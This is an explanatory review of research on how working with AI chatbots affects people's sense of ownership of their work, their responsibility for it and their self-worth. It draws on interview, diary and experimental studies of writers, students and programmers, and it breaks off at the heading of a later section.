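# How working with AI chatbots affects people's sense of ownership and self-worth

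## What does it mean to feel that work is your own?

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. Management researchers developed the idea to describe how employees feel about jobs, projects and companies that legally belong to somebody else. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, now apply it to writing and images that people make with chatbots. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes their worry that people may feel less attached to text they wrote with AI and less responsible for it, so that the tools make writing more efficient but weaken authorship. Another concern is self-esteem, a person's overall judgement of their own worth. It rests partly on competence, and it is unclear how it is affected when a machine does the competent work.

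An analyst who has to write a report on last quarter's sales might type one line into a chatbot, read the draft, correct a figure and send it off under her own name. If her manager then tells her it is the best report she has written, is the report hers?

Legally, it most likely belongs to her employer, as it would if she had typed every word. But legal ownership is a poor guide to whether work feels like your own. Polimetla, Gero and Glassman interviewed 21 creative professionals for *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership*. One was a painter who keeps the copyright in commissioned pieces but still picked them as work that felt little like their own.

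By putting her name on the report, the analyst has also told other people that she is its author. She may believe this claim, half believe it or feel like a fraud. In 2024, Draxler and colleagues used the term "AI ghostwriter effect" for one mismatch between claim and feeling, in which people do not feel they own AI-written text but still do not name the AI as its author.

Her sense of agency is the feeling of controlling her actions and their results. She may have plenty of that, since she asked for a report and got one. But a diner who orders soup and gets it also has control, and doesn't feel that she made the soup. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), an interview study of creative writers, makes a similar distinction between agency and ownership. It puts control over the system and the writing process under agency, and authorship, style and voice under ownership.

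Psychological ownership is the feeling that the report is hers. She can have that feeling or the legal right to the report without having the other, and the manager's praise doesn't establish either one.

### Control, knowledge and investment

The standard account of how this feeling develops comes from the management scholars Pierce, Kostova and Dirks. In *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations* (2001), they argued that people can feel ownership of many things at work, and that the feeling grows in three ways: by controlling the thing, by coming to know it intimately, and by investing oneself in it. In a 2003 article, they defined psychological ownership as feeling as though a thing, or a piece of it, is one's own. The phrase "a piece of it" matters for work with chatbots because someone could feel that a report's argument is theirs but its sentences are not.

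The theory covers words and ideas as well as objects. Its working-paper version, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* by Pierce, Dirks and Kostova, draws on William James, who in 1890 counted a man's "reputation and works" as part of his self, along with his house and his bank account. James wrote that a man feels triumphant when these things prosper and cast down when they dwindle. The paper also cites the psychologist Susan Isaacs, who in 1933 described young children who insisted that a nursery rhyme was "theirs" if they had heard it first, and that nobody else could sing it without permission. The children had not written the rhymes, so making something is apparently not the only way to feel that it is yours. Nothing in the theory rules out feeling ownership of text that a machine produced.

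The theory does predict that the feeling will be weak if all three routes stay closed, and a one-line prompt comes close to closing them. If the analyst had written the report herself, she would have decided what to lead with, which region's figures to dwell on and how bluntly to say that March was poor. She would have gone through the spreadsheet until she understood why sales fell, and spent an afternoon putting her own judgement and phrasing into the report. With the one-line prompt, the model makes nearly all of those choices before she sees the report, and she controls only whether to accept or reject the result. She knows the report as a reader would, and has put only a few minutes into it.

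She could do more than write a one-line prompt. If she drafted the report and had the chatbot criticise it, or spent an hour arguing with the chatbot's outline, each of the routes to feeling that the work is hers would open again to some extent. An experiment described in Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* fits this. Feelings of ownership fell by nearly 20% when people generated responses and copied them, while people who used AI to develop their own ideas scored about the same as people working without it.

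It is less clear how separate the three routes are. In a doctoral thesis on the products of teamwork, Goncalves built a scale to measure control, investment and knowledge directly. Among individuals, investment in a product and intimate knowledge of it were linked to better team outcomes through a shared feeling that the product was "ours"; control does not appear in that result. At the level of whole teams, the three experiences formed one global measure. This is unsurprising, since people who control a piece of work usually know it well and have put time into it. In chatbot research, a one-line prompt reduces control, knowledge and investment all at once, so an experiment that only compares it with unaided writing cannot show which reduction weakened the sense of ownership.

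In the Harvard interviews, professionals each described one finished project that felt strongly like their own and one that did not, first in their own words and then using a list of possible factors. In their own words, they talked most about control, which took up between a quarter and a third of their comments. A filmmaker who had ghostwritten scenes for someone else's film, with no say in how the director shot or cut them, felt "not even a little bit of ownership". Limits that came from the medium, or that people had set for themselves, did not reduce their sense of ownership. Participants rarely mentioned effort, and when the interviewers raised it, most said it made no real difference. Yet they rated effort higher for their high-ownership projects than for their low-ownership ones. They may underrate how much effort contributes to ownership, or effort may simply tend to accompany the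 projects people control and care about. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, and they covered creative projects in general, with no focus on AI.

### Why ownership might matter to self-worth

A person can feel no ownership of a report and not mind, just as most people do not need their expense claims to express who they are. The argument that ownership matters to self-worth comes from several older lines of research, none of which was about chatbots.

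The most direct evidence comes from the workplace. In *Psychological ownership and feelings of possession*, Van Dyne and Pierce surveyed three samples of employees and found that feeling ownership of one's organisation helped to predict organisation-based self-esteem, roughly the sense that one counts at work, even after they allowed for job satisfaction and commitment. It did not help to predict performance. The link is a correlation and could run the other way, since people who think well of themselves at work may find it easier to call the company "mine". The finding also concerns attachment to an employer over years, and a single report is a much smaller thing to feel ownership of.

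Self-determination theory offers a reason why the analyst's praise might feel empty. In *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being* (2000), Ryan and Deci argued that people have three basic psychological needs: competence (being effective), autonomy (acting from one's own choice) and relatedness (being connected to others). Satisfying these needs supports well-being and intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Positive feedback can raise intrinsic motivation by making people feel competent. But Ryan and Deci, citing experiments from 1978 and 1982, say that feeling competent has this effect only if people also experience the behaviour as their own doing. They also report that people who act from motives they endorse have higher self-esteem than people who act under outside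 pressure, even when both groups feel equally capable.

This suggests that praise will do little for the analyst if she believes the chatbot wrote the report. But autonomy in this theory is about choice, and she chose to use the chatbot. She would have less autonomy if her manager had ordered her to use it. Ryan and Deci also restrict the claim to activities that people already find interesting, so if she finds sales reports tedious, she had no intrinsic motivation to lose. Kind words from her manager may still help meet her need for relatedness.

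Albert Bandura studied a narrower feeling, self-efficacy, which is confidence that one can do a given task. In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) traced it to four sources of information: one's own accomplishments, watching others, verbal persuasion and bodily states such as anxiety. He held that one's own accomplishments are especially influential because they rest on personal experience of mastery. Successes raise confidence and repeated failures lower it, particularly when the failures come early. Much of his evidence came from the treatment of phobias, where patients who faced the thing they feared improved more than those who only imagined facing it.

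On this account, the praised report gives the analyst persuasion but not mastery. She has been told that she writes well, but she has not found out whether she can. Watching the chatbot write well gives her a different kind of information and brings in social comparison, which means judging one's own ability against someone else's. Help does not always spoil mastery, though. In Bandura's preferred treatment, the therapist demonstrated the feared activity, such as picking up a snake, performed it jointly with the patient and provided protective aids. The patient took part rather than just watching and being congratulated. By analogy, a chatbot that helps someone through a hard paragraph they are writing could build confidence in a way that a finished report would not.

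The last line of research is about labour. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA effect*, had people assemble IKEA storage boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets. Across four studies, people valued things more when they had made them themselves. They saw their own amateurish work as close in value to an expert's, and expected other people to agree. If the same holds for reports, the analyst should value the chatbot's version less than one she had laboured over, even if the chatbot's is better.

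NeoAcademic's *Unfolding the IKEA Effect* (2011) points out that the participants could not customise anything, so assembly seems to produce the effect without any creative control. This fits poorly with the Harvard interviews, where people's sense of ownership depended almost entirely on control and little on effort. However, how much someone thinks a box is worth is a different measure from whether it feels like theirs, and a box is simpler than a report. Norton and colleagues also found that the effect faded when people failed to finish or took apart what they had built. A chatbot could help here, because someone who would have abandoned a report halfway might get some of the effect by finishing it with assistance.

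Little of the research connects these ideas directly to AI. *Between the Spark and the System* describes an online experiment in which 400 people did a creative task with an AI system that either supported their work or automated it. The supporting version produced stronger feelings of ownership, which were associated with a stronger creative role identity, the sense of being a creative person. This is a mediation result, a statistical account in which the type of AI system affects identity through ownership. The experimenters controlled which system people used but not how much ownership they felt, so the evidence that ownership affects identity is weaker than the evidence that the type of system affects ownership.

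### How researchers measure the feeling

Nobody can observe psychological ownership, so researchers ask people about it. Usually, participants rate how much they agree with a statement such as "I feel like this writing was purely produced by me". Researchers often use several statements and average the scores. The other method is to ask participants what share of the work is theirs. *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026), a paper on artistic ownership, cites a 2025 study of co-writing with such an answer as its title: "It was 80% me, 20% AI".

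Dividing credit by percentage is different from rating ownership on an agreement scale. Percentages have to add up to 100, so giving the AI more credit leaves less for the person. On an agreement scale, a writer can feel that a text is entirely theirs and still grant that the AI did a lot. Percentages are also ambiguous because people may be dividing different things. The analyst might say 5% if she is thinking of words and 50% if she is thinking of who knew that the company needed the report. And although the two can look alike in a headline, a 20% fall in an average rating doesn't mean that people gave the AI 20% of the credit.

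There is little agreement among researchers about what to ask, even when they use scales. Some asked who a text should belong to. Joshi and Vogel asked about personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional attachment. Others let participants decide what "ownership" meant, and the participants talked about ease, plot, style or enjoyment. Polimetla, Gero and Glassman found "little consensus on what ownership entails" and wrote their 2025 paper largely in response. They proposed nine dimensions of creative ownership and checked which of them appeared in a sample of ten papers.

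| Dimension | What it covers | In the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Whether the work reflects one's values, personality and identity | Among the most common |
| Occupancy | How often the work is on one's mind | Absent |
| Recognition | Whether other people give one credit for it | Absent |
| Control | How far one made the creative decisions | Among the most common |
| Intentionality | How deliberate those decisions were | Occasional |
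| Effort | Physical and mental work | Occasional |
| Production | How closely one worked on the physical product | Absent |
| Abstraction | How closely one worked on the concept | Among the most common |
| Interdependence | How independently one worked | Among the most common |

Participants rated all nine higher for projects that felt like their own than for those that did not. Ratings for the low-ownership projects varied far more, which suggests that there are many ways for work to stop feeling like yours. The test was easy to pass, because participants chose both projects themselves and were unlikely to pick forgettable ones. Polimetla and colleagues concede that other researchers could divide the concept differently. For instance, they leave out pride, and one writer in their study agreed that pride in a piece had little to do with owning it.

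The analyst's case shows how this disagreement affects results. She will say no if asked whether she produced the report alone, but she may well say yes if asked whether she feels responsible for it, since her name is on the cover and she will have to answer for any mistakes. Recognition could raise her score further. A filmmaker in the interviews said that the more credit you get for your work, "the more you feel that it's yours". Two research teams could measure her sense of "ownership" at the same time and disagree about whether the chatbot had reduced it.

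Studies also differ, less visibly, in whether they treat a concept as part of ownership, a cause of it or an effect of it. Pierce and colleagues treat control as a route to ownership, Polimetla and colleagues treat it as part of ownership, and *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* treats it as a separate matter of agency. Joshi and Vogel's questions include responsibility, while Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, treat it as a consequence and find that lower ownership fully accounts for the lower responsibility people feel after AI assistance. Avey and colleagues (2009), in *Psychological Ownership*, made self-efficacy one of four components of their workplace scale, so if a study using that scale found that ownership and confidence fall together, the result would come partly from the questionnaire itself.

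Polimetla and colleagues recommend that researchers report a separate score for each dimension instead of a single overall score, and state which dimensions an experiment changed and which it measured. Until that is normal practice, comparisons are safest within a single experiment, where people with and without the chatbot answer the same questions. Measured ownership may drop more in one study than in another because the first study's chatbot did more harm, or only because its researchers asked who produced the words.

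## How do people describe work they made with a chatbot?

Open questions let people say what "ownership" means to them, whereas a rating scale fixes the meaning in advance. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not, and to say what had made the difference. In August 2026, 117 people began the survey, of whom 52 finished it and 64 described at least one task. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, social media and university mailing lists. The sample leaned towards highly educated, white, mid- or late-career people who used AI heavily and could afford to pay for it themselves.

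Answers like these can show the range of people's experiences and suggest what causes them, but not how common each one is. Everyone who finished this survey had to give one example of a task that felt like theirs and one that didn't, so someone who felt detached from their work once a year contributed as many examples of detachment as someone who felt it every day. Interviews have a similar weakness, because people who volunteer to talk about AI may be those with strong feelings about it.

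### Leading and approving

Most explanations were about who had led the work. Respondents kept their sense of ownership when they made the decisions, went back and forth with the AI or rewrote its output, but lost it when they only approved what the AI produced. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. Other people's use of AI could have the same effect. One respondent felt less proud of a joint project as the deadline approached and the students working on it increasingly used AI to fill gaps.

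This agrees with the Harvard interviews about creative projects, in which people talked about control more than anything else. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Wei and colleagues took the idea of comparing two projects from those interviews. But students in a very different setting said much the same. For *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* (2026), Li, Xian and Du interviewed 50 students at five Chinese universities and collected 128 short written accounts of particular occasions when students had used AI. One student said of an assignment whose structure and wording came from the AI, "I only accepted and modified it." Another, who had used AI to write an essay quickly, could not say what thinking had gone into it.

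A philosophy student in the same study wrote the argument first and then told the AI to argue against it. A postgraduate in a technical subject used AI for almost every assignment, but he always started from his own plan and overruled the AI when he disagreed. His work still felt like his, so frequent AI use does not by itself make people feel detached from their work. Li and colleagues called the two patterns "dependent outsourcing" and "reflective collaboration". They had this contrast in mind before they started, so it is not very surprising that the accounts fit it, although they did look for cases that didn't.

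In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 19 professional freelance writers each wrote two passages of about 200 words, using an assistant that suggested next sentences when asked. Most considered the result authentic as long as they had contributed more than the AI. They judged contribution by "content gatekeeping", meaning deciding what goes in, regardless of who came up with the words.

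Gatekeeping seems much like approving, which Wei's respondents said was not enough. The difference may be the number of decisions. The analyst who accepts a finished sales report makes one decision, at the end. Nearly all of the writers said they start a piece with some direction in mind, and the assistant offered them one sentence at a time, so each choice also steered what came next.

*Between the Spark and the System*, the Munich experiment that compared supportive with automating AI, tested this pattern. Its 400 participants, all living in the UK, took the role of a journalist and produced a short article. About half wrote a draft of around 100 words and then had the AI improve it. The rest entered a title and some keywords, got a draft from the AI and could edit it. On a seven-point scale, ownership averaged 5.45 among those who wrote first and 3.97 among those who began with the AI's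 draft, a gap of about one standard deviation. Identification with the role, measured with statements such as "I found myself thinking like a journalist", averaged 5.14 in the first group and 4.37 in the second, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

An average of 3.97 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the typical person who started from the AI's draft did not disown the article. Scores in that group were also more spread out, so some people felt that an article drafted by the AI was very much theirs. Part of the gap comes from the questions, because one of the six ownership statements was that the article "felt like a product of my own efforts", and people who had typed the first draft could agree with that as a matter of fact. Nobody wrote without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether having AI polish people's drafts reduces their sense of ownership.

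Half of the participants wrote about the shortage of teachers and half about pineapple on pizza. The researchers expected the type of AI help to matter more for the weightier topic, but found no sign of this. A typical participant spent 11 minutes on the whole study, which is little time to come to care about teacher recruitment or to identify as a journalist. The findings therefore concern a passing sense of being a journalist, and a working journalist might have much more to lose.

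### Work they could not explain

Some of Wei's respondents did not see work as their own because they did not understand it. One, who had produced software with AI, said, "I really don't understand much of the codebase." This person did not consider the software their work at all, did not feel responsible for it and expected to be annoyed if it ever needed fixing. Another did not know enough about the topic to judge whether the output was any good, so could not call it "mine". Pierce, Kostova and Dirks would predict this, since intimate knowledge is one of their three routes to ownership.

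In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an AI assistant. Beforehand, some watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched one that also explained how it worked. Based on what participants said, the researchers concluded that feelings of control and ownership depended more on what the tool let people do than on how well they understood how it worked.

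Students often discovered that they didn't understand their work when somebody asked them a question about it. One of the Chinese students submitted an essay that the teacher called well structured, then could not tell a friend its main argument. Another, whose code passed every test, could not explain in an oral exam why one of the loops was there, and wrote, "I felt like a fraud."

Li and colleagues connect these experiences with what they call competency anxiety, people's worry that their ability is falling behind the work they hand in. One postgraduate got an A for an AI-assisted literature review but knew they couldn't have produced anything close to it in an exam: "That scared me more than a low grade would have." Some students responded by practising without AI or by writing an outline before they opened the chatbot. Others felt ashamed and hid their use of AI. Students who had clear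 rules and useful feedback were more likely to treat AI as something they could learn to use well.

Students were less anxious when they could explain and defend their decisions, but owning the work did not always end their worry. One postgraduate checked the AI's answers carefully and still feared becoming someone who can only check answers, not solve problems. Poor character was also not the only reason to outsource work. One student spent three weeks on an assignment that a roommate finished in two hours with AI, and they got the same grade.

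*Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* (Selim, 2024) reported similar worries from earlier interviews with 23 postgraduates who used ChatGPT. Eleven described feeling dependent on it, and 12 worried about losing skills. These figures count only the people whose interviews contained each theme, so they are not estimates of how common the feelings are. By the same method, just 8 of the 23 valued ChatGPT's practical help, which is hard to believe of a group who had all chosen to use it.

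Going without a chatbot lets people compare the work they make with and without it. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked 10 frequent chatbot users in South Korea, six of them students, to work without AI for four days and keep a diary. Several said that work they did with AI felt "not their own". A graduate student who had to come up with ideas without AI said, "it really felt like it was mine."

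But participants found work slow and frustrating during the four days without AI. They put tasks off until the study was over and settled for worse English in their emails. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. All 10 participants said that AI had got in the way of developing their skills, but the researchers had picked them partly because they scored as dependent on it. One, a graduate student in computer science, decided that learning to code without AI was not worth the effort, since her job was research.

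### Losing a voice

People often disowned writing they made with a chatbot because of how it sounded. "It sounded nothing like me," one of Wei's respondents wrote, adding that AI emails sound "very vanilla". Some gave the AI samples of their writing and instructions about tone, and said the results still felt like theirs. Even then, one found that the output left out some of their point of view.

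One respondent felt more ownership of a piece "because AI failed so horribly". The bad draft had made it clear what they wanted to write instead. If people come to feel that a text is theirs partly by disagreeing with a poor draft, better models could weaken that feeling by giving them less to disagree with.

Voice meant more than style to the professional writers. When Hwang and colleagues asked them what made writing authentic, 16 of the 19 talked about putting their own experience, feelings or identity into it. Fewer mentioned whether a reader could recognise them from the text. A poet with more than 20 years' experience recalled ghostwriting articles on subjects they had no feeling for, and knowing at the time that the work was inauthentic. No AI was involved, so at least some of what writers fear from chatbots is already familiar to some people who write for clients.

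The writers tried two versions of the assistant, a generic one and one that worked from a sample of their own writing. Most preferred the personalized version because it helped preserve their voice. They also distrusted it, because suggestions that sound like their own writing are easier to accept. Many believed they had contributed more with the generic version because they had to revise its suggestions more often.

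The computer's records showed no significant difference between the two versions in how often writers asked for suggestions or what share they accepted. The writers may still have been right, because they were talking about revising, which this comparison did not cover. But they gave these opinions after the researchers had told them which version was which, and knowing that one was generic could easily have led them to remember it as harder work.

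Readers were less worried than the writers. Hwang and colleagues showed 30 keen readers three passages by the same writer, two written with AI and one without. The readers liked all three about equally, and on average thought the AI-assisted passages preserved the writer's voice at least moderately well. But they didn't know the writers' other work, so they would have struggled to notice if something subtle was missing. And if authenticity depends on what a writer put into a piece, readers' enjoyment can't establish whether it is authentic.

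### Pride and new abilities

Wei and colleagues found that people were more likely to say they could have done a task without AI when it did not feel like theirs. For the task that did not feel like theirs, 63% answered "definitely yes", compared with 42% for the task that did. If AI help simply reduced ownership, we would expect people to feel most ownership of the tasks they could easily have done alone.

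Some of the work people felt most strongly about was work they could never have produced alone. Two respondents had wanted for years to make children's books or graphic novels but could not draw, and one had given up writing for children as a result. With AI producing the illustrations, one of the two wrote, "I feel like I'm truly honoring my younger self." Another respondent compared using AI to directing a human paralegal, and added, "That's my job." These people felt they owned the idea and direction of the work, and did not seem to mind that AI had carried it out. Wei and colleagues wonder whether this feeling would last if an expert criticized the work in detail, which nobody in the survey had to face.

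The tasks people didn't feel ownership of were more often routine emails, lookups and formatting, which they could do well themselves but preferred not to. One respondent contrasted "a task that I wanted to have ownership of" with one they would rather not have had at all. This makes the 42% and 63% hard to interpret. People might feel little ownership of a routine email even if they typed every word, so the low ownership may have come from the kind of task and not from the AI. The sample was also small. At most 64 people described tasks, so the gap amounts to about 13 people. The result does show that people can need the AI's help and still feel that the work is theirs.

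*If the Machine Is As Good As Me* (Kobiella, Flores López and colleagues, 2024) reports both pride and detachment among 21 young professionals on a course in Munich. For two weeks, they kept diaries while writing an industry report with the free 2023 version of ChatGPT. One was proud of having found the right prompt at the fourth attempt. Another thought it didn't matter who came up with a good idea as long as the team had one. A third had handed in high-quality work but felt that it was ChatGPT's. Participants recorded 86 days on which they used ChatGPT. They gave high ratings for productivity on 56 of those days but for accomplishment on only 30.

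Participants complained in their diaries that correcting the chatbot's output slowed them down, but in interviews afterwards they said it made them feel more accomplished because the corrections were their own contribution. The chatbots of 2026 need far less correcting than the one they used, so people taking the same course now would save more time but might have less to be proud of.

Students in Selim's interviews also said that using chatbots improved how they saw themselves. One, who used ChatGPT for homework, chores and advice, said, "It makes me feel I am more capable." But a student could feel more capable with a chatbot and less capable without one, and the worries about losing skills in the same interviews suggest that some did.

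### Programmers

Programmers give some of the bleakest accounts. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), Alami, Paja and Tiwari interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company about a year after it began promoting AI tools. One engineer said that the final product "feels like something I didn't make anymore". Another, who had always thought of himself as someone who writes code, said "now I'm a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code." A third had worked hard at moving quickly around a large body of code and had been proud of that skill, but felt it no longer counted for much.

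All 10 engineers in the sample described some disruption to their identity as craftspeople, compared with one of the three architects, who design systems at a higher level, and none of the three testers or five managers. The result is not conclusive, because a single remark in an interview was enough to count. The researchers were also studying psychological costs, so they invited people to raise concerns and to say how it felt to be responsible for code they had not written. One of the 10 worked under client rules that barely allowed him to use AI, so some of the loss may have been anticipated and not yet felt. Nearly everyone interviewed had at least a decade in the industry, and people who learned to program with AI might not feel the same loss.

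The differences between jobs are more informative than the total. A tester said that AI found gaps in her tests and that she really liked working with it. One architect called himself a "prompt monkey" and complained that AI was taking away the fun parts. But he was delighted that he could build prototypes without waiting for a programmer: "I suddenly had a developer in my back pocket." Alami and colleagues suggest that the loss depends on how much AI takes over the work in which people use their expertise. This would also explain the would-be illustrators in Wei's survey, since they had never been able to draw the pictures that AI made for them.

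Other studies of programmers have had more positive findings. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, 2025), based on observations of 13 experienced developers and written answers from 99, found that they enjoyed working with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The developers kept control of the design and used their expertise to direct the agents. In the other accounts, this kind of control goes with a sense of ownership.

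Expertise is not reliable protection, however. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported feeling less in control of their code and less often deeply absorbed in it when they used AI. These differences were larger for more experienced engineers, who may be better at directing an AI but also have more of their old way of working to lose. Surveys of the whole occupation would be needed to estimate how many programmers feel each way.

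Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, call the new work "supervisory engineering", which means directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. The term covers both engineers who plan each step and those who read through whatever the AI produces, and these interviews suggest the two could feel very differently about the result. Some of the Danish engineers have started setting aside time to write code by hand. One does it at the start of every day because "if you don't use it, you lose it".

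## How much does AI help weaken the sense of ownership?

People who describe their own work with AI have usually chosen which tasks to hand over, and they may have handed over the ones they cared about least. Experiments remove that choice by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. The two groups should then be alike on average at the start, so if the AI group reports less ownership afterwards, the AI is the likely reason.

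### Students who wrote code with ChatGPT

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students, most of them beginners, 30 minutes to complete three short programs in C. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. Afterwards, students in the ChatGPT group said they considered 45% of their submitted code their own, on average, compared with 81% in the Google group.

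The students also rated four statements about ownership on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 2.92 with ChatGPT and 4.30 without. The gap was slightly more than one standard deviation on both measures, which is large for a psychology experiment. When asked who should count as the author, half of the Google group claimed sole authorship, compared with only two of the 29 ChatGPT users. Eleven of the ChatGPT users would have named ChatGPT as a co-author or the main author.

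The Google group had some help from Google, which may be why its average was 81% rather than closer to 100%. Three of its members would have listed Google as a secondary author. The gap might have been wider if the comparison had been with students who had no help.

The 45% is also an average over students who used ChatGPT in two very different ways. Fifteen of them pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution they got back. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Answers among the 29 ChatGPT users varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so few of them may have felt that about half of the code was theirs.

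The ChatGPT group scored higher than the Google group on the programs, 89% against 69%, but lower on a quiz about the work, which students took without access to their code. The quiz scores were 41% for the ChatGPT group and 53% for the Google group. Two days later, they were 39% and 52%. These are averages for different groups of students, so they don't show that any individual both gained marks and remembered less by using ChatGPT.

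Immediately after the session, 85% of the Google group could accurately reproduce a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. This gap did not grow significantly over the two days, so the students who used ChatGPT apparently took in less while they worked and then forgot at about the same rate as everyone else.

The ChatGPT users also spent less time on their code, averaging about 16 minutes compared with 24 for the other group. They said the later tasks were harder, but their reported effort rose less than the other group's. These findings fit Pierce and colleagues' theory that knowledge and investment lead to a sense of ownership. They don't show that poor knowledge of the code caused the low sense of ownership, because using ChatGPT could have caused both separately.

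### Writing, problem-solving and pictures

Rose and colleagues tested the theory more directly. They had 138 people complete a writing task with or without an assistant based on GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. Those who used the assistant reported less control over the text, less investment of themselves in it and less knowledge of it. They also reported less self-congruity, the feeling that the text fitted who they were. This is close to what writers mean when they complain that AI text does not sound like them.

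In the researchers' statistical model, these four changes lowered psychological ownership, and that loss of ownership accounted for the whole drop in how responsible people felt. As in the Munich experiment, the researchers controlled only the help people got, so the later links are less certain. People might, for example, have called a text less their own because they felt less responsible for it. The four feelings also fell together, so their effects are hard to separate.

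The largest gap in ownership between writing alone and writing with AI comes from a very small study. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on general topics such as technology and farming. They wrote one paragraph alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with chatbots deliberately made harder to use. After each paragraph, participants rated the statement "I feel a strong sense of personal ownership over this writing" from 1 to 5. The average was 4.71 for the paragraph written alone and 2.00 for the one written with the ordinary chatbot.

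A fall of 2.71 points is very large on a scale where the biggest possible fall is 4. But the same people rated all eight paragraphs within about half an hour, so they could compare the chatbot's paragraph with one they had just written themselves, which probably widened the gap. The researchers had also told them to use the chatbot, and with its help they spent only about three minutes on the paragraph. Few people would feel attached to three minutes' work on a topic someone else had picked. When participants later wrote down what they remembered, they scored 0.88 out of 1 for the paragraph they wrote alone and 0.38 for the chatbot one, the same pattern as in the programming students' recall.

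Ownership also falls in tasks that aren't mainly about writing well. For *Support Or Substitution* (2026), Freise and Moritz had 136 people solve problems without ChatGPT, with it, or with it and guidance on writing prompts. Both ChatGPT groups performed better than the group without it but felt less ownership of the result. ChatGPT also made people feel less rushed, but their sense of ownership fell without a significant change in how mentally demanding they found the task.

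In *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art*, Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) had 300 people in China produce a digital artwork about future cities and nature. People who worked without AI felt the most ownership, those who wrote prompts and refined the images felt less, and those who only picked from images the system had already made felt the least. However, the group without AI submitted a concept for an artwork, while the other two groups had a finished picture. People may find it easier to feel full ownership of an idea than of a picture, however the picture was made.

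In two other writing experiments, which tested different designs of AI help, the help also lowered people's sense of ownership. *From Planning To Revision* reports a drop with any AI assistance among 253 people writing short essays, and *Who Owns the Text?* reports a drop of 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale.

### The MIT essay study

The most debated study followed people for longer. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reported on 54 people, most of them students, from five universities in the Boston area. Each person came to three sessions, and the whole study took four months. They wrote essays in 20 minutes while wearing caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain. The questions, taken from the SAT, a US university admissions test, asked for opinions on subjects such as loyalty and happiness. One group used ChatGPT, another used search engines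 without AI answers, and the third used no tools.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* mainly claims that the ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different areas is linked. It also concludes that ownership was lowest in this group, based on an interview question about how much of the essay was the writer's own and how much came from ChatGPT or the internet. Eighteen people returned for an optional fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The table gives the paper's counts of people who claimed the whole essay as their own.

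| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 2 | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| 3 | 12 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 (after switching) | 5 of 9 | None took part | 8 of 9 |

In every session, fewer people claimed the whole essay as their own with ChatGPT than without tools. But the gap in the second session was small enough that chance could easily have produced it. In the first session, people who used a search engine were less likely to claim the whole essay than people who used ChatGPT.

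That result looks different if partial claims of ownership are included. In the first session, three ChatGPT users said that none of the essay was theirs, but no search user did. The search users who didn't claim full ownership put their share at 70% or 90%. The answers listed for that session average roughly 74% ownership for ChatGPT users, 90% for search users and 99% for people with no tools. In the second session, the ChatGPT average was about 94%, only five points below the average for people with no tools.

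It is hard to say why claims of ownership rose so much between the first two sessions. Once people knew what the interviewers would ask, they may have paid more attention to the text or relied less on the chatbot. None of the ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from their first essay, but 14 of the 18 could do so in the second session. But full claims of ownership dipped again in the third session, and in a group of 18, two people changing their minds is enough to cause that dip.

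In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) list many problems with the study. They calculated that a study with this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They could not work out how the researchers had chosen and corrected their many statistical tests of the brain recordings. They also found inconsistencies, including a contradiction between the original paper's results and discussion sections about a finding from the fourth session.

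These criticisms weaken the claims about the brain more than the claim about ownership. A small sample is a serious problem when researchers run hundreds of comparisons and look for modest differences. It is less serious for a single question with a gap as big as 9 of 18 against 16 of 18. The ownership gaps in the programming experiment were also about twice the size Stanković and colleagues assumed in their calculation.

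Two of their other points do affect the ownership result. The paper gives interview answers for only some of the participants. For the first session, it lists ownership answers from 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users and 13 of the 18 search users, so the averages of 74% and 90% could shift by several points if the missing people answered differently. The critics also object that the question was about who had produced the essay, so the answers may describe what people contributed rather than how they felt about it. The same objection applies to the programming students' 45%, because Bergh and Vassar adapted their percentage question from this interview. But those students also gave low ratings on a scale designed to measure the feeling itself, so the wording of the percentage question can't explain their whole result.

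### A poster and a school survey

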